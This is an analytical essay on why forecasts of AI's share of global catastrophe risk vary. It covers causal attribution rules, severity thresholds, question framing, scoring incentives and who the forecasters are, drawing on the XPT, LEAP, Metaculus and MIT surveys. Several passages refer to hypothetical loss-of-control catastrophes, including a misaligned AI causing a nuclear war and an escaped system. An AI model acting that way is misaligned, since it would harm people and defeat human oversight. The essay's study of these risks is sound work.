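
Suppose again that the XPT superforecasters' 0.8% estimate for engineered pathogens assumed no help from AI, and that AI help would multiply the risk by five, or by about 1.33 with the safeguards in the biological-risk study. The table shows how AI's share would depend on the rule for what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI.

| How AI-assisted epidemics count | AI's share without safeguards | AI's share with safeguards |
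|---|---|---|
| Never as AI | 17% | 23% |
| As AI if they wouldn't have happened without it | 44% | 26% |
| As AI whenever it helped, if every attacker uses it | 50% | 34% |

The choice of rule changes AI's share by 33 percentage points without safeguards and by 11 points with them. Most of the 11 points comes from counting attacks that would have happened anyway. Good safeguards would therefore reduce the risk and make AI's share depend less on which rule is used.

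Nuclear war raises the same problem. The superforecasters put its risk at 4%. If they attributed none of these wars to AI, but one in four would not have happened without it, for example because an AI system raised a false alarm, reclassifying those wars would raise AI's share of the total risk from 24% to 35% without changing the total.

A rule that counts only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI can have just as large an effect in the other direction. The 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to classify every kind of catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence by how intensely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether their goals match people's. It then estimates how often each scenario involves loss of control.

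The result is 35% for loss of control and 65% for all other catastrophes caused by AI, including nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. A mixed case, such as a misaligned AI that brings about a nuclear war, counts as loss of control. At the time, Metaculus users gave a 46% probability that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. If 35% of the catastrophes caused by AI involve loss of control, counting only those lowers the probability to 16%.

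Reducing the 46% to 16% makes sense only if Metaculus users included catastrophes without loss of control in their 46%. If they had left those out, and the 35% is right, AI-related catastrophes would make up 46/0.35, or 131%, of all global catastrophes, which is impossible with only one catastrophe per century. Either the users included some misuse and AI-assisted wars, or they would have disagreed with the essay's split. The 16% is only a rough indication, because the split is based on informed guesses about worlds in which general AI arrives by 2070. For unrecoverable catastrophes, the essay's split is much more even, at 5.7% for loss of control and 6.0% for other routes, so the same exclusion would reduce the AI risk by only about half.

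Excluding misuse also changes some people's forecasts much more than others'. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group and the skeptics each estimated the risk that AI would deliberately cause extinction and the risk that people would deliberately use AI to cause it. Excluding misuse would cut the concerned group's combined estimate by about 4% and the skeptics' by 60%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates would grow from 250 to 600, so a narrower definition of AI catastrophe can make the two sides look further apart.

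In these examples, the rule changes AI's share by 10 to 35 percentage points. Different ways of counting separate catastrophes changed it by only three points. The rule's effect is also as large as the gap between some groups of forecasters, but how much of the real disagreement it explains depends on how people read the questions.

The best rule depends on what the share is for. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know how many catastrophes would not happen without it, so a but-for rule is a natural choice, as long as the government also considers the catastrophes AI might prevent. A foundation that funds research on AI's goals needs the narrower share for loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks by whether a human or an AI is responsible and whether the harm is intended. It treats AI-assisted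 biological and nuclear weapons as intentional human acts, and lists checks on customers and action against malicious users as suitable responses. Those checks would do little against a rogue release from inside an AI company. Forecasters could avoid much of the problem by giving separate estimates for misuse, accidents and loss of control, which readers could then add up to suit their purpose.

### How severe the harm has to be

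The severity a question requires can affect the probability more than its rule about causes. Of the questions above, lbiii's has one of the broadest causal rules, but its 76 forecasters put the probability at only 2% in October 2025 because the question requires that fewer than 5,000 people remain. By contrast, Manifold traders gave a 73% chance that AI will be blamed for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035.

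The threshold matters especially for understanding MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts rated 24 risks from AI, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons, on a five-step scale of harm. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments add no new protections. With practical, cost-effective protections, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

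Those numbers are far higher than the 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 given by LEAP's median expert. If the 18 risks were independent and had a 10% chance each, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, since one attack could involve several of them, but even a single 10% risk is more than thirty times LEAP's figure.

The two groups are forecasting very different things. MIT's definition of "catastrophic" includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. MIT FutureTech's severity scale puts both a total surveillance state and an existential threat to humanity at its top level. A million deaths is about 0.012% of humanity, roughly one eight-hundredth of the number needed for a global catastrophe. The fictional pandemic in the Munich exercise killed 60 million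 people, 60 times MIT's threshold but less than 1% of humanity.

A sufficiently expensive event could meet the survey's threshold without killing anyone, but news reports can easily leave this out. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the survey as finding a one-in-five chance within five years that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions, which isn't the same as a 20% chance that millions of people die.

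Thresholds in dollars are also hard to compare. Several forecasts set one threshold in deaths and another in dollars, and an event has to meet only one of them. The last column of this table shows the dollar threshold divided by the death threshold.

| Forecast | Deaths | Or damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, catastrophic harm | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| AI models' forecasts of incidents, Forecasting Research Institute | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
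| Manifold, AI incident | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| LEAP, smaller AI disaster, Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

A cyberattack that does $150 billion of damage and kills nobody would count as a catastrophe under the definitions used by MIT, LEAP and Manifold, but not under the one used for the AI models' forecasts. MIT would put it in the same category as an epidemic that kills a million people.

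Losses from ordinary crime could approach the same level. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI progresses rapidly, LEAP's experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. A year of online fraud would not count as a global catastrophe if the term means the death of a tenth of humanity.

MIT's figures can't give AI's share of catastrophes, even at MIT's own threshold, because the experts rated only risks from AI. A very large number of other events would also meet that threshold. Several Atlantic hurricanes since 2005 have each done more than $100 billion of damage, and COVID-19 killed millions of people. At that level of harm, a catastrophe from some cause within five years is close to certain, so even if AI had a 20% chance of causing one, it could still cause only a small share of the total.

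## How the wording of the question and the choice of respondents move the answer

Forecasters who agree on what counts as a catastrophe and what counts as caused by AI can still give different answers depending on the form of the question. The most striking evidence comes from a survey of 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT.

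### Percentages and odds

When the graduates gave their estimates as percentages, their medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the 6% and 3% from the XPT's experts. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. The respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

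| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| AI's implied share | 40% | 50% | – |

The estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. The lower answers aren't obviously better, because both groups in the XPT put the probability of extinction from natural causes alone at about 0.004% (1 in 25,000), which is 600 times the graduates' second estimate for all causes together.

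The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. The odds format could have lowered answers because people mostly see odds like "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries, and percentages in connection with elections, which either side might win. But the examples, which included lightning deaths, could also have lowered answers on their own. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results proposed the two missing versions, one asking for percentages after rare examples (such as 0.0003% for lightning) and the other asking for odds after common ones (such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die).

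The institute didn't try the odds format on the XPT's experts or superforecasters, who gave percentages. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team and would probably have been smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be very large. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by a factor of 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 260,000.

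AI's share of the risk hardly changed. The graduates' estimate of AI risk fell by a factor of 600,000, but the odds that AI is the cause rose by a factor of only 1.5, because their estimate of total risk fell by a similar factor. The implied shares of extinction risk in the XPT were 38% for superforecasters and 50% for experts, so the share stays between 38% and 50% across three groups and two question formats. This agreement may partly reflect how people answer. Someone who has just written "1 in 15 million" for extinction, and has no firm view about AI, might simply double the 15 million and write "1 in 30 million" for AI, which is half the total risk.

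Asking for AI's share directly also usually produces answers in the range where forecasting has been studied most. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. Nearly all estimates of AI's share are in that range, while most estimates of AI risk are far below it.

Researchers knew before the tournament that estimates of very small probabilities are unstable. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) noted that people give near-zero probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and otherwise ignore them. They proposed practice exercises with probabilities below 1%, and diagrams that break a rare event into a chain of more likely steps, so that forecasters seldom have to produce a tiny number unaided. They also suggested that forecasters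 could choose an order of magnitude before giving an exact figure, or compare each risk with a familiar one.

A simpler check is to show people what their answers imply. A forecaster who gives 1% for all pathogens and 0.8% for natural ones would see that they had attributed 80% of that risk to natural pathogens, and could then change either number.

### How the list of causes changes the share

The format of the number mainly affects the size of the risk. The list of possible causes can affect AI's share of it.

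"Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" and "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" are about the same event. But Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* that the first wording pulls people's estimates toward 1/2 and the second toward 1/7. The first sounds like a choice between two possibilities, and the second like a choice among seven days.

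The options a question lists can also change the answer. A person who knows nothing about the possible causes of a catastrophe, and so treats the options as equally likely, would give AI 50% if the options are "AI" and "not AI", but 14% if they are AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change, nanotechnology, natural pandemics and everything else.

Fox and Robert Clemen call this tendency "partition dependence" in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the effect for both single events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

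Clemen and Canan Ulu later described such judgments with a simple formula in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. In a version for separate causes, with *n* causes on the list and a weight *w* on the equal split,

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × (the share that the person's evidence supports)

Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 30% share for AI, and the forecaster gives a weight *w* of 1/4 to an equal split among the options. The forecaster will say 35% if the options are "AI" and "not AI", and 26% if the question lists seven causes. This nine-point difference comes entirely from the wording, and it would be larger for someone with less evidence, who would presumably give the equal split more weight.

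Betting doesn't remove the effect. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Ulrich Sonnemann and colleagues found signs of partition dependence in a laboratory experiment, a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football, and data from horse races and markets in economic statistics. When they divided a range of outcomes into smaller intervals, participants' probabilities for the intervals added up to more than the probability of the whole range. According to The Journalist's Resource, the median difference was 20 percentage points for basketball and 15 for the World Cup. Traders can profit from such a gap, but apparently too few did so to close it.

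The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had explained a related effect in 1994 with *support theory*. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

People tend to judge an event more likely when a list of its parts replaces a general description, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked. Tversky and Koehler call this replacement *unpacking*, and their theory predicts inconsistent answers, such as rating a war anywhere in the world as less likely than a war in one region.

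For example, suppose someone gives AI a support of 4 and "something else" a support of 6, so AI's share is 40%. If the question replaces "something else" with nuclear war (4), engineered pathogens (3), natural pandemics (2) and other causes (1), the alternatives have a total support of 10, and AI's share falls to 4/14, or 29%. Listing the ways AI could cause a catastrophe has the opposite effect. If naming misuse, accidents and loss of control raises AI's support from 4 to 6, and the alternative is still just "something else", AI's share rises to 50%.

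Asking forecasters for separate estimates of misuse, accidents and loss of control would make it clearer what they count as AI, but the estimates would probably add up to a higher AI risk than a single question would give. Dividing the other causes just as finely should reduce this distortion, though nobody can say exactly what an equally fine division would be for AI and nuclear war.

The XPT's superforecasters don't show the pattern that support theory predicts, since their medians for the named causes add up to less than their totals. Answering all the questions in one tournament may have made them more consistent, or the shortfall may come from using medians.

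### Checking the Metaculus shares against each other

On Metaculus, users answer a separate yes-or-no question about each cause, so nobody sees the full list while answering. The table compares the earlier snapshot of the series, now including biotechnology, with later forecasts for four of the causes.

| If a global catastrophe occurs, the cause is | Past snapshot | Later reading | Forecasters at later reading |
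|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 34% | 25% | 468 |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 22% | 272 |
| Biotechnology | 27% | – | – |
| Other risks | 21% | – | – |
| Natural pandemics | 11% | – | – |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 10% | 279 |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2% | 183 |
| **Total** | **132%** | **118%, with the snapshot's figures for the missing three** | |

The shares can legitimately add up to more than 100% if two catastrophes with different causes can happen before 2100. With a base probability of 33% and independent causes, the total hazard over the century is −ln(1 − 0.33), or 0.40. Dividing this hazard among the seven causes in the snapshot's proportions and converting each part back into a probability gives risks that add up to 38.5%. The shares should therefore add up to 38.5/33, or 117%.

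Overlap could thus explain 17 of the 32 excess points in the snapshot. With the later readings and a base probability of 35%, it could explain all 18 excess points. Both estimates are generous because they assume that forecasters carefully considered the chance of a second catastrophe and that the questions cover every catastrophe before 2100. If forecasters considered only the first catastrophe, the shares should add up to 100%.

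Using medians probably hides some of the inconsistency. When the Metaculus median for AI was 35%, the mean was 40.2%, and when the median for nuclear war was 26%, the mean was 30.3%. If the same people answered every question and each person's shares added up to 100%, the means would also add up to 100%, but the medians would probably add up to less.

The answers about climate change are especially lopsided. On Metaculus, the median is 10%, but the middle half of answers runs from 2% to 40%. The mean must be at least (0 + 2 + 10 + 40)/4, or 13%, which is what it would be if every answer were as low as those three numbers allow.

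Partition dependence would also produce an excess, because every yes-or-no question pulls answers toward 50%. If people's evidence supports shares that add up to 100%, Clemen and Ulu's formula predicts a total of

7 × w/2 + (1 − w) = 1 + 2.5w

The pull toward 50%, *w*, would have to be about 13% to produce the whole 132%. But then nobody would give any cause less than 6.4%, and the median for nanotechnology was 3%. If *w* is the same for every cause, that median means *w* can be at most 6%, which would produce an excess of at most 15 points. The pull could be stronger for AI, because people are less sure about it.

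The remaining explanation is that different people answer each question. Even if all of Metaculus's forecasters on nanotechnology also answered the AI question, they would make up only 39% of its respondents. A user especially worried about AI might answer only that question, and one who fears nuclear war might answer only the nuclear one. The medians could therefore be inconsistent even if each user's own forecasts are consistent. Nobody has to reconcile the answers, and Metaculus users don't earn anything by pointing out that the total is too high.

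Forecasts on Manifold have also contradicted each other, and more obviously. In early 2025, its traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000, even though any disaster that meets the first threshold also meets the second. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

Scaling the Metaculus shares to add up to 100% would lower AI's share from 34% to 26% in the snapshot and from 25% to 21% in the later readings. With a base probability of 35%, the AI risk based on the later readings would fall from 8.75% to 7.4%. This correction assumes, as a guess, that every share is too high by the same proportion.

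### Rewards that arrive after 2100

Metaculus will close its question about nuclear war on January 1, 2100. Most people who have answered it won't live to see their scores, and nobody will if humanity dies out. One Metaculus user half-jokingly recommended giving extinction the lowest possible probability, because that forecast earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't.

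The same reasoning affects the conditional share, though less strongly, because most people survive most global catastrophes. Take a forecaster who believes the Metaculus medians of February 2025, a 40% share for AI and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people. Suppose the corresponding chance for other catastrophes is 8%, and that nobody awards points after such a disaster. The forecaster can then expect points after half of AI catastrophes and 92% of the others. Among the catastrophes that pay out, AI's share is

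0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.92) = 27%

A forecaster who wanted only points would therefore answer 27% while believing 40%.

The usual reply is that the reward is too distant to tempt anyone. One rough estimate is that Metaculus has a 6% chance of existing in 2100, a current user has a 1% chance of being alive then, and that user has a 15% chance of still caring about the points. Multiplied together, these come to about 1 in 11,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh such a small expected reward.

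If that is right, though, the points give people just as little reason to think hard. Forecasters lose nothing by answering carelessly, so accuracy on these questions depends on curiosity, pride and a sense of duty. The reply is also weaker for questions with deadlines a few years away, because forecasters can reasonably expect to receive their points.

Markets have an additional problem, because a trader who bets on a distant event can't use the money in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid both problems with a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. It ends in 2027 without an answer, and Manifold then cancels the remaining bets. Traders keep the profits from shares they have already sold, so they are betting on how other traders' opinions will change before then. In early 2025, this market stood at 13%, while an ordinary one on nearly the same question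 stood at 5%.

The ordinary market's probability may have been too low because only bets on survival can pay out. But people who agree with Yudkowsky are also more likely to find and trade in his market, so comparing the two markets doesn't isolate the effect of incentives. A market that rewards people for predicting opinion can also become inaccurate, because its payouts don't depend on whether extinction happens.

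Scoring rules also matter, because the common *Brier score* barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Karger and colleagues give it as 2(1 − f)², where *f* is the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened, 0 is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 1.96, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores 2.00. The logarithmic score, ln(f), is −4.6 for the first forecaster and −13.8 for the second. Karger and colleagues prefer it for existential risks because it gives forecasters a reason to think about whether a risk is 1% or 0.0001%.

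In the XPT, between 3% and 6% of the answers to four questions about extinction were exactly zero, and most of the zeros came from superforecasters. These answers probably mean "too small to bother with". Someone who gives zero to an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. If a person gives zero for extinction from every cause, AI's implied share of the risk is undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

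Forecasters may also become less careful when nobody can soon prove them wrong. In their 2025 paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. These believers also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face less risk of embarrassing feedback. But sincere forecasters who expect AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would also give extreme answers only for later dates. The overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of bias, because the institute could check them immediately.

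### Who takes part

About 42% of the XPT's experts and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted. Effective altruists try to find ways to do the most good, and many consider AI one of the greatest dangers of the century. The experts were therefore an unusual sample of people who study these risks.

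This can have changed their median by only a limited amount. In the most extreme case, where all of the 42% gave higher answers than everyone else, the median of the remaining 58% would be the answer at the 29th percentile of the whole group. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives the 45th percentile, so excluding the effective altruists could make much less difference. Attending a meetup is also a weak sign of what someone believes, and a person might have gone because they were already worried about AI.

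About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter argued that joining was a much stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already made forecasts in their spare time. The experts who joined and stayed might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity this century. The commenter suggested giving participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group.

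Participants' own accounts give more ordinary reasons for losing interest. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another wanted calls to discuss disagreements properly. A third sometimes found the tournament tedious but continued because they had promised to take part, believed forecasting was valuable, and wanted the money. People who already thought these risks were important probably found the work easiest to justify, in which case dropout would also have tilted the sample toward them. But if experts left mainly because they were busy, their leaving may not have changed the median much.

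Selection raises AI's share only if it brings in people who are more worried about AI than about other dangers. The XPT's experts only partly fit that description. Effective altruists tend to rank nuclear war well below AI as a threat to humanity's survival, as Ord did with an estimate of 0.1% for the next hundred years. Yet the XPT's 13 nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure, even though his covers a broader category of disaster. This is slight evidence that the tournament attracted some people who were pessimistic in general. Such pessimism affects estimates of AI risk more than it affects AI's share.

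## Whether any forecast of the share can be relied on

Wording and selection matter more because nobody can yet compare these forecasts with what happened. For the same reason, some critics think governments should ignore the numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in most detail, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a probability that nobody can justify to those people. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they think companies may find them useful.

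### The argument against the numbers

A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, a tested theory or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, known as a *reference class*, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Steinhardt, who compiled the record of historical catastrophes, points out in *Forecasting AI overview* that most expert forecasters treat a reference class as a strong starting point. That is a good reason to look for one, but the choice matters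 far more for AI than for drivers, since estimates based on species that met a more capable competitor ran from 0 to 67%.

Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency varies with size. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI, by contrast, depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a tested model of either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one attempt to build quantitative models, but each model takes up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. The method uses tests of AI's hacking ability, which provide little basis for predicting a catastrophe that kills 800 million people.

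A good record is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because it doesn't require the forecaster to explain anything. But skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone who predicts elections very well announced that aliens will land within a year, few people would believe it. Skill at forecasting rare events is also hard to measure. Suppose forecaster F always gives an event's true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that F outscores G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

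These numbers grow roughly as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, where ε is the lowest probability that G will give. Raising ε to 5%, LEAP's estimate of AI risk by 2100, lowers them to about 160,000 and 64 million. With either value of ε, a forecaster can overstate the probability of every rare disaster and still have an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause among people who work on AI safety. They also blame the logarithmic score, which leads an unsure forecaster to answer toward the high end. For example, someone torn evenly between 0.01% and 10% gets the best expected score by answering 5%. This last point is weaker than the others, because 5% is the correct overall probability for someone who really is that unsure.

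In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that the numbers would be useful even if they were right. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never seriously considered that laptops and game consoles might supply it. A correct share for AI could be just as unhelpful to a government that didn't know whether to expect an escaped system or a terrorist with a chatbot. Harford also thinks people often make predictions for small talk, attention or reputation. He explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts accountable by giving each prediction an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting for the result, but this method is not much help with a prediction that everyone will die.

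Harford also worries that talk of AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This is a better objection to p(doom) than to the share, because nobody can estimate the share sensibly without thinking about those dangers.

*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares today's forecasts of AI doom to the computer models of the 1970s that predicted collapse from overpopulation. Recht argues that in both cases, charts and numbers make the predictions seem objective when they are not, and people without technical expertise lose their say in decisions that affect their lives. Recht adds that many predictions about AI describe what companies with enormous resources are already trying to build. If so, the risk depends partly on choices that people can still make.

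A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that a large asteroid is less likely to kill us because astronomers would probably try to deflect it, so the low chance is no reason to stop preparing. The risk if nobody did anything is easy to work out for asteroids but not for AI, because making a system controllable is also part of making a good product. A low forecast of AI's share may therefore come from confidence that people will work hard on safety, in which case it can't justify working less hard.

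### Two uncertain numbers instead of one

The share depends on the non-AI risk as well as the AI risk, so it might seem even less reliable than an estimate of AI risk alone. The odds formula shows how much worse it is. Suppose a forecaster's best estimates of the two risks are equal, but the AI risk could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction and the non-AI risk by a factor of 2. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine on a logarithmic scale like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

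√(1² + 0.30²) = 1.04, and 10^1.04 = 11

The odds could therefore be wrong by a factor of 11, which puts AI's share anywhere between 8% and 92%. A forecaster this unsure knows almost nothing about the share. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the AI risk, so the range would still be 9% to 91% if the non-AI risk were known exactly.

Exaggerating every risk by the same factor leaves AI's share unchanged, but never forecasting a risk below 1%, as G does, can inflate it. If the AI risk is really 0.01% and the non-AI risk is 7%, AI's true share is 0.14%, but G would put it at 12.5%. A similar minimum could hardly explain LEAP's 50%, because the experts' median AI risk of 5% is well above it.

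The share also avoids the mathematical problem with rare events, since most estimates of it are between 20% and 80%. But testing those estimates requires global catastrophes. If one forecaster says 25%, another says 50%, and the second forecaster is right, each catastrophe would favor the second by a factor of about 1.15 on average, so it would take about 21 catastrophes to favor the second by 20 to 1.

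### Reasons to estimate it anyway

One reply to the critics is that people who choose between dangers already rely on some view of their relative size. The mathematician Timothy Gowers long worried more about climate change than about AI, but recently agreed to advise an institute for mathematical research on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Anyone choosing between work on AI and climate change needs a similar estimate for climate change, even if they never write it down.

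However, such a choice implies only that the share is above or below some threshold. Suppose a foundation thinks that a grant could remove either 1% of the AI risk or 2.5% of the nuclear risk. If the disasters would be equally deadly, the AI grant prevents more expected deaths only if the AI risk is more than 2.5 times the nuclear risk. By choosing the AI grant, the foundation commits itself to the view that AI makes up more than 71% of the two risks combined, but it doesn't have to decide whether the share is 75% or 95%.

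Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments instead choose policies that help across the whole range of estimates, including a negligible risk. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might be one, because it guards against attackers whether or not they use AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One of their readers objected that this is a confident forecast too, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. A foundation with a fixed budget would still have to compare AI with other causes of catastrophe.

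Stating forecasts as numbers can also reveal disagreements that words hide, even if none of the numbers are correct. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They take this as evidence that people understand the same number in very different ways. But without the number, nobody would have known that her optimism included a 15% chance of doom. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also used numbers this way, and found that they disagreed much more about AI's goals than about its abilities.

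Another reason, which Ezra Karger gives in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that tracking forecasts over time shows how beliefs about risks and policies are changing. If a person always exaggerates by the same factor, a doubling of their estimate is still informative. But this comparison works only if the same people answer each time, which may not be true of the falling Metaculus share.

### The first results from the XPT

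The XPT included questions with early deadlines so that researchers could later check whether accurate forecasters held particular views about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, published in 2025, reports the first results. It covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI tests, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy.

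Both groups underestimated AI. This table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
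| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, their four ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' forecasts. But most of the results probably have the same cause, faster progress in AI generally. If they count as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is closer to 2.5 to 1.

The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts in each field expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which was right for AI and wrong for climate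 technology. Their success with AI may therefore be partly due to a general expectation of rapid change.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. The college graduates were much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending current trends. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

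Forecasters' accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, so comparing accuracy has not so far settled the dispute between a 24% share and a 60% share. A real link could still exist, because 38 questions leave a lot of room for luck and most participants were similarly accurate.

The errors about AI do matter to forecasters who gave AI a low share because they expected slow progress. In LEAP's slow scenario, the risk from AI is 2% out of a total of about 7%, and in its rapid scenario it is 10% out of 15%. For someone who thinks the scenarios equally likely, the average is 6% out of 11%, a share of 55%. If that person treats the test results as 2.5 times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, the probability of the rapid scenario rises from 50% to 71%, and AI's share rises to 61%. That is a fairly small change for such a large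 surprise. The calculation assumes that LEAP's experts are right about how dangerous rapid progress would be, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including some about nuclear weapons, epidemics and the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that it exists, and the experts gave 9%. Once these questions resolve, researchers will know whether people whose eight-year forecasts were accurate hold different views about the rest of the century from people whose forecasts weren't.

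### Predicting other people's predictions

For the long-term questions, the XPT relied on reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say. In theory, careful people will reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, so the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the answer yourself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has matched ordinary scoring in some real cases, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, but they doubt that it works for AI, where extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Participants in a future tournament could also look up the XPT's medians and predict something similar.

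In the XPT, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower risks. Hadshar compares the best-scoring fifth of each group with the whole group.

| AI risk by 2100 | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
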